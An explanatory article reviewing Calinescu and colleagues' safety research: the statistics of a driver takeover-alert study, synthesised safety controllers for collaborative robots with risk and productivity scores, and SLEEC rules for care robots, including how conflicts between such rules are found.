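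Even this probably overstates what the study can show about drivers in general. A two-group t-test with 46 degrees of freedom uses 48 observations, which matches what appears to be the sample: four drivers who each completed two drives with six takeover requests per drive. The test treats the observations as if they came from 48 unrelated people. But a driver with quick reflexes contributes 12 quick reactions, and the driver's tiredness or practice can affect all six reactions within a drive. Further requests to the same four people would reveal very little about other drivers.

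If each driver made one drive under each condition, it would be better to average the six reactions in each drive and compare each driver's two averages. Differences in reflexes between drivers would cancel out, which could make the comparison more precise. However, this would leave only four differences to analyse, so the t-value would have to exceed 3.18 to reach the 5% threshold, compared with 2.01 for 48 independent observations.

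The comparison condition, in which a person issued the warnings by hand, also limits what the study can show. The study tests whether the automated system warns drivers better than a human operator does. That may be a demanding test, since an operator who can see the driver might time warnings well. But because the study had no condition without alerts, it cannot show whether alerts of either kind improve takeovers, as the controller's design assumes.

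Participants perceived more interference from the automated system than from the manual warnings. This is discouraging because nuisance is one of the two quantities that DeepDECS minimises, but with so few participants the result is as uncertain as the difference in reaction time. The model's nuisance scores might not match what people find annoying, or the team might equally have accepted more nuisance in return for less risk when choosing the controller.

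A related study from the University of Virginia had clearer results. In *Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA*, Pakdamanian, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested "context-aware advisory warnings" (CAWA), which remind drivers to stay alert before any takeover request arrives and change form depending on what the driver is doing. The researchers compared them with spoken warnings that did not adapt, and found statistically significant benefits for takeover safety and drivers' awareness of the situation. The adapted warnings also demanded less attention, and participants preferred them.

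The demonstrator decides whether to warn based on how fit the driver seems to take over, whereas CAWA matches the warning to the driver's activity. In DeepDECS, the network takes the driver's activity as an input, but the controller receives only the resulting attentiveness level, so it must treat a semi-attentive driver on the phone the same as one with a book. Adding the activity to the model would let the search choose between a sound and a vibration accordingly, but would require estimating more probabilities. CAWA's comparison group also received warnings, so neither study measures the effect of alerts compared with giving none.

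## People in Calinescu's other safety research

In Safe-SCAD, the driver is part of the safety system because the car may need them to take over. In Calinescu's other research, people are workers whom a controller must protect from a robot, or users whose wishes and values limit what a robot may do.

Calinescu's public pages describe research aims but give no opinions on how closely people should oversee machines. Calinescu's home page mentions an appointment as an "AI Champion", which involves helping to introduce responsible AI in the NHS and social care. RAi UK's *AI Champions announced to drive responsible artificial intelligence* lists the other champions, many of whom are hospital consultants. Calinescu has also co-authored studies of what the public and emergency doctors think of medical AI, which appear in the University of York's *Research papers*. Readers can only infer any broader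 view on human oversight from the research, nearly all of which is joint work.

### A worker beside a robot

CSI:Cobot ("confident safety integration for cobots") had the same funder and dates as Safe-SCAD, and Calinescu led York's part in both. Cobots are robots that share a workspace with people. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) introduced a way to compute safety controllers for cobots, a year before they applied related methods to drivers. Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) developed the method further with partners at the University of Sheffield in *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*.

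Both papers model a work cell at a British company, where an operator and a robot arm exchange parts at a workbench and the arm carries them to a spot welder. The operator might reach across the bench while the robot is using it, walk into the cell while the machines are running, or stand close to the active welder. A light barrier at the bench and a laser range finder near the welder detect these situations.

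The simplest controller shuts everything down whenever a person intrudes, and somebody then has to restart the cell. Gleirscher and Calinescu wanted fewer such stops. In their guide for engineers, *Verification of deciding requirements*, the controller detects the intrusion, switches the machines to a suitable safety mode, alerts the operator, and lets work resume once the danger has passed. Depending on the mode, the robot may stand still with its power on, limit its force, or adjust its speed to the person's distance.

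Gleirscher and colleagues calculated what the different responses would cost. The figures below are scores from their model, not measurements in the factory.

| Response when both use the workbench | Response when a person enters the cell | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Full stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit force | Full stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Full stop | Limit force | 46.26 | 49 |
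| Full stop | Adjust speed to distance | 48.15 | 59 |
| Limit force | Limit force | 49.90 | 58 |
| Limit force | Adjust speed to distance | 51.42 | 68 |
| No controller | No controller | 64.19 | 291 |

Limiting the robot's force at the bench, instead of stopping it, raises productivity by 21% and adds only 9 points of risk. The next most productive option adds another 40 points of risk for a 3% gain in productivity. The fourth row is not Pareto-optimal, because the fifth is both more productive and slightly less risky. The researchers relied more on judgements about which activities are more dangerous than on accurate numbers, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the size of the differences between them.

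The 2022 paper also reports 77% fewer accidents with a controller. This figure comes from calculating, for each situation where a hazard already exists, the probability that the cell returns to safety without an accident. With the controller, the average probability rose from 87% to 97%. This average counts every hazardous situation equally, however rarely it occurs, so it does not predict how many accidents a factory would avoid. In the worst situation, the probability was 63% with or without the controller.

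As with the driver, the model needs figures for human behaviour. The 2020 example assumes a 10% chance that the operator enters the cell knowing that the machines are active, a 5% chance that the range finder misses the entry, and a 20% chance that an undetected entry leads to an accident. Multiplied together, these give one accident from undetected entry per 1,000 opportunities to enter.

Covid-19 restrictions kept the researchers out of the laboratory for part of the project, so they tested the controller on a digital twin, a detailed computer simulation of the cell. In 100 tests, a simulated operator reached across the bench and then walked to the welder, pausing for different lengths of time. The controller detected and handled every hazard, which is encouraging, but a controller that failed 3% of such tests would still pass all 100 about 5% of the time.

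The researchers then added a second operator. While one person reached across the bench, the other walked up to the welder. The welder stayed active, and the controller gave no warning. The researchers had modelled only one operator, who must leave the bench before entering the cell. They say a fuller risk assessment would normally cover two operators, but that the case was not relevant to this process. The test shows how much a "verified" controller depends on people behaving as modelled. The engineers' guide states a similar assumption explicitly, requiring trained operators to behave "within reasonable limits".

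A later case study, *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022), involved a robot that moves around the shop floor. The controller can respond to a hazard on one of the robot's journeys by stopping (delay 20, risk 0), slowing down (delay 13, risk 2) or taking a detour (delay 15, risk 1). It may also choose between these at random with set probabilities. Always taking the detour is better than stopping half the time and slowing down the other half, which would give an average delay of 16.5 for the same risk of 1.

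Stefanakos and colleagues also assumed these values, though they note that cameras or wearable sensors could supply real ones. They report one run on a digital twin, in which the robot stopped for the operator and later resumed. According to the log, the operator was beside the robot's station 14 seconds before the stop request. The robot was idle then, so the run is little evidence of how the controller would handle a moving robot. The researchers left a test on the real machine to future work.

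A cobot controller, unlike the one in the car, can usually remove the danger by changing what the machine does. It may ask the worker to leave, but it doesn't rely on the worker being alert or ready to take control. So the cobot models track where the operator is and allow for mistakes, but have no attentiveness level like the driver's. Like the driver models, they account for nuisance to the operator.

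### Turning a principle into a rule

Risk and nuisance scores cannot express everything people might want from a robot. A care robot could reduce risk by calling an ambulance after every fall, even when the person objects. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules are meant to deal with such cases.

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how to write rules based on these norms, check them and build them into a system. Calinescu, Ana Cavalcanti and Beverley Townsend work at York, Marsha Chechik at the University of Toronto and Lina Marsso at Polytechnique Montréal. The method for deriving the rules comes from a 2022 paper by Townsend and seven colleagues, including Calinescu. Sinem Getir Yaman was the first author of the papers on the language for writing the rules.

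Their main example is a robot from the ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction) project. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook a pasta dish, and it can call for help after a fall or fire. The project team chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

Suppose the people consulted about the robot want it to respect the user's autonomy. That principle is too abstract for a machine to follow, so they choose something concrete to stand for it, such as the user's assent. They then link assent to something the robot can do, such as recognising a spoken answer. Under the resulting rule, when the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, but if the person does not assent, it must not call for four minutes.

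A rule can have several exceptions, and their order matters. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, a 2026 paper that builds on Townsend's method, gives the example of a care robot that a user has asked to open the curtains. The robot refuses and explains why if the user is undressed, but opens the curtains anyway if the user is also highly distressed. The paper also reports that treating "unless" as a simple "or", as earlier formal versions did, leads to logical inconsistencies when exceptions accumulate.

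### Finding conflicts between rules

Rules that seem sensible separately may be impossible to follow together. Another ALMI rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds one minute after a user falls and refuses help, this rule requires a call within three minutes of the fall, but the fall rule forbids one until four minutes have passed.

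The SLEEC-TK toolkit can find such conflicts automatically. It translates the rules into a formal language for events and time, then uses a model checker to look for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together. It also finds redundant rules, which a robot already satisfies by obeying another rule.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calls to one minute, which removes the conflict because the smoke rule always allows two minutes. But the fall rule then protects the user's refusal for only one minute, even when there is no fire. An exception for smoke alarms would preserve more of the user's autonomy, and the researchers do give the smoke rule priority in their description of the finished robot. When the software finds that two rules conflict, people still have to decide which value to prioritize.

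The original fall rule has a more dangerous flaw. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule would forbid the robot to call for help when help was most needed. Comparing pairs of rules would not reveal this, since the fall rule is consistent with itself. A second tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks all the rules together against behaviour the robot must avoid and purposes it must be able to fulfil. The tool finds that the rules make it impossible to save an unresponsive person, but only if somebody has included saving such a person among the purposes.

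The fix is to let a refusal block the call only if the user is responsive. The robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. A similar problem arises in a car when a driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, because the car's sensors may not distinguish a driver who chooses not to respond from one who has fainted.

Once the rules are consistent, other tools can check whether a robot's design obeys them. In one faulty ALMI design, the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes too long to abandon that task. The checker finds a sequence of events in which five time units pass before the call, although the rule allows four. This is a yes-or-no result about a model of the robot, so it does not show how often a real robot would be late. The rules also assume that the robot understands the user's answer correctly, much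 as the 2021 driver model assumed that DeepTake was right.

The 2026 paper illustrates this process on ALMI, but does not test whether people fare better with a robot that follows the rules. Calinescu and his four co-authors acknowledge that nobody can write rules for every circumstance and that those affected may disagree about what the rules should be. They say that developers who cannot resolve such problems should cancel the system, and they call that a positive outcome. This is the closest Calinescu's recent work comes to stating a position on the limits of automation.

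### What rules could add to Safe-SCAD

Researchers working on SLEEC rules have suggested that Safe-SCAD would benefit from such rules. Starting with the law, they say the system should recognise when it can no longer drive legally and safely, and alert the driver to take over. They also want its alerts to convey what the problem is and how serious it is. A full set of legal requirements for the car would still have to be drawn up.

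The 2021 controller already chooses between types of alert, but only by their effects on nuisance, progress and risk. Those scores don't account for whether the driver has agreed to the monitoring. Heart rate and sweating can reveal more about a person than whether they are ready to drive. In an invented example, a car might start measuring heart rate when the driver switches on automated driving, but use only the eye tracker and the car's own sensors if the driver has not consented.

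Under that rule, DeepTake might make more mistakes without the heart-rate data, so engineers would have to measure its errors again and compute a controller for drivers who refuse. If a driver refused all monitoring, an ALKS car could not meet the UN requirement to keep judging whether the driver is available, so the system would have to stay off. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a similar conflict in health care, where a user asks for vital-sign monitoring to stop while the assessed risk is high.

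A search for controllers could use both rules and scores. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that SLEEC rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions and do not set its overall objectives. The search could therefore discard every controller that breaks a rule and look for the best trade-offs among the rest. For example, a rule that an inattentive driver must always receive at least one alert would exclude the controller that does nothing and reduce the 280 trillion candidates in the 2021 example to about 28 trillion.

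Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while an agent's sensors and decisions work in fractions of a second. DeepDECS checks the driver every 4 seconds, and a car that asked for permission each time would distract the driver.

Drivers would probably have to be given less freedom to refuse than the ALMI user. Someone who declines an ambulance after a fall mainly risks their own health, but a driver who declines alerts while relying on automation also endangers passengers and other road users, who have not agreed to the risk.
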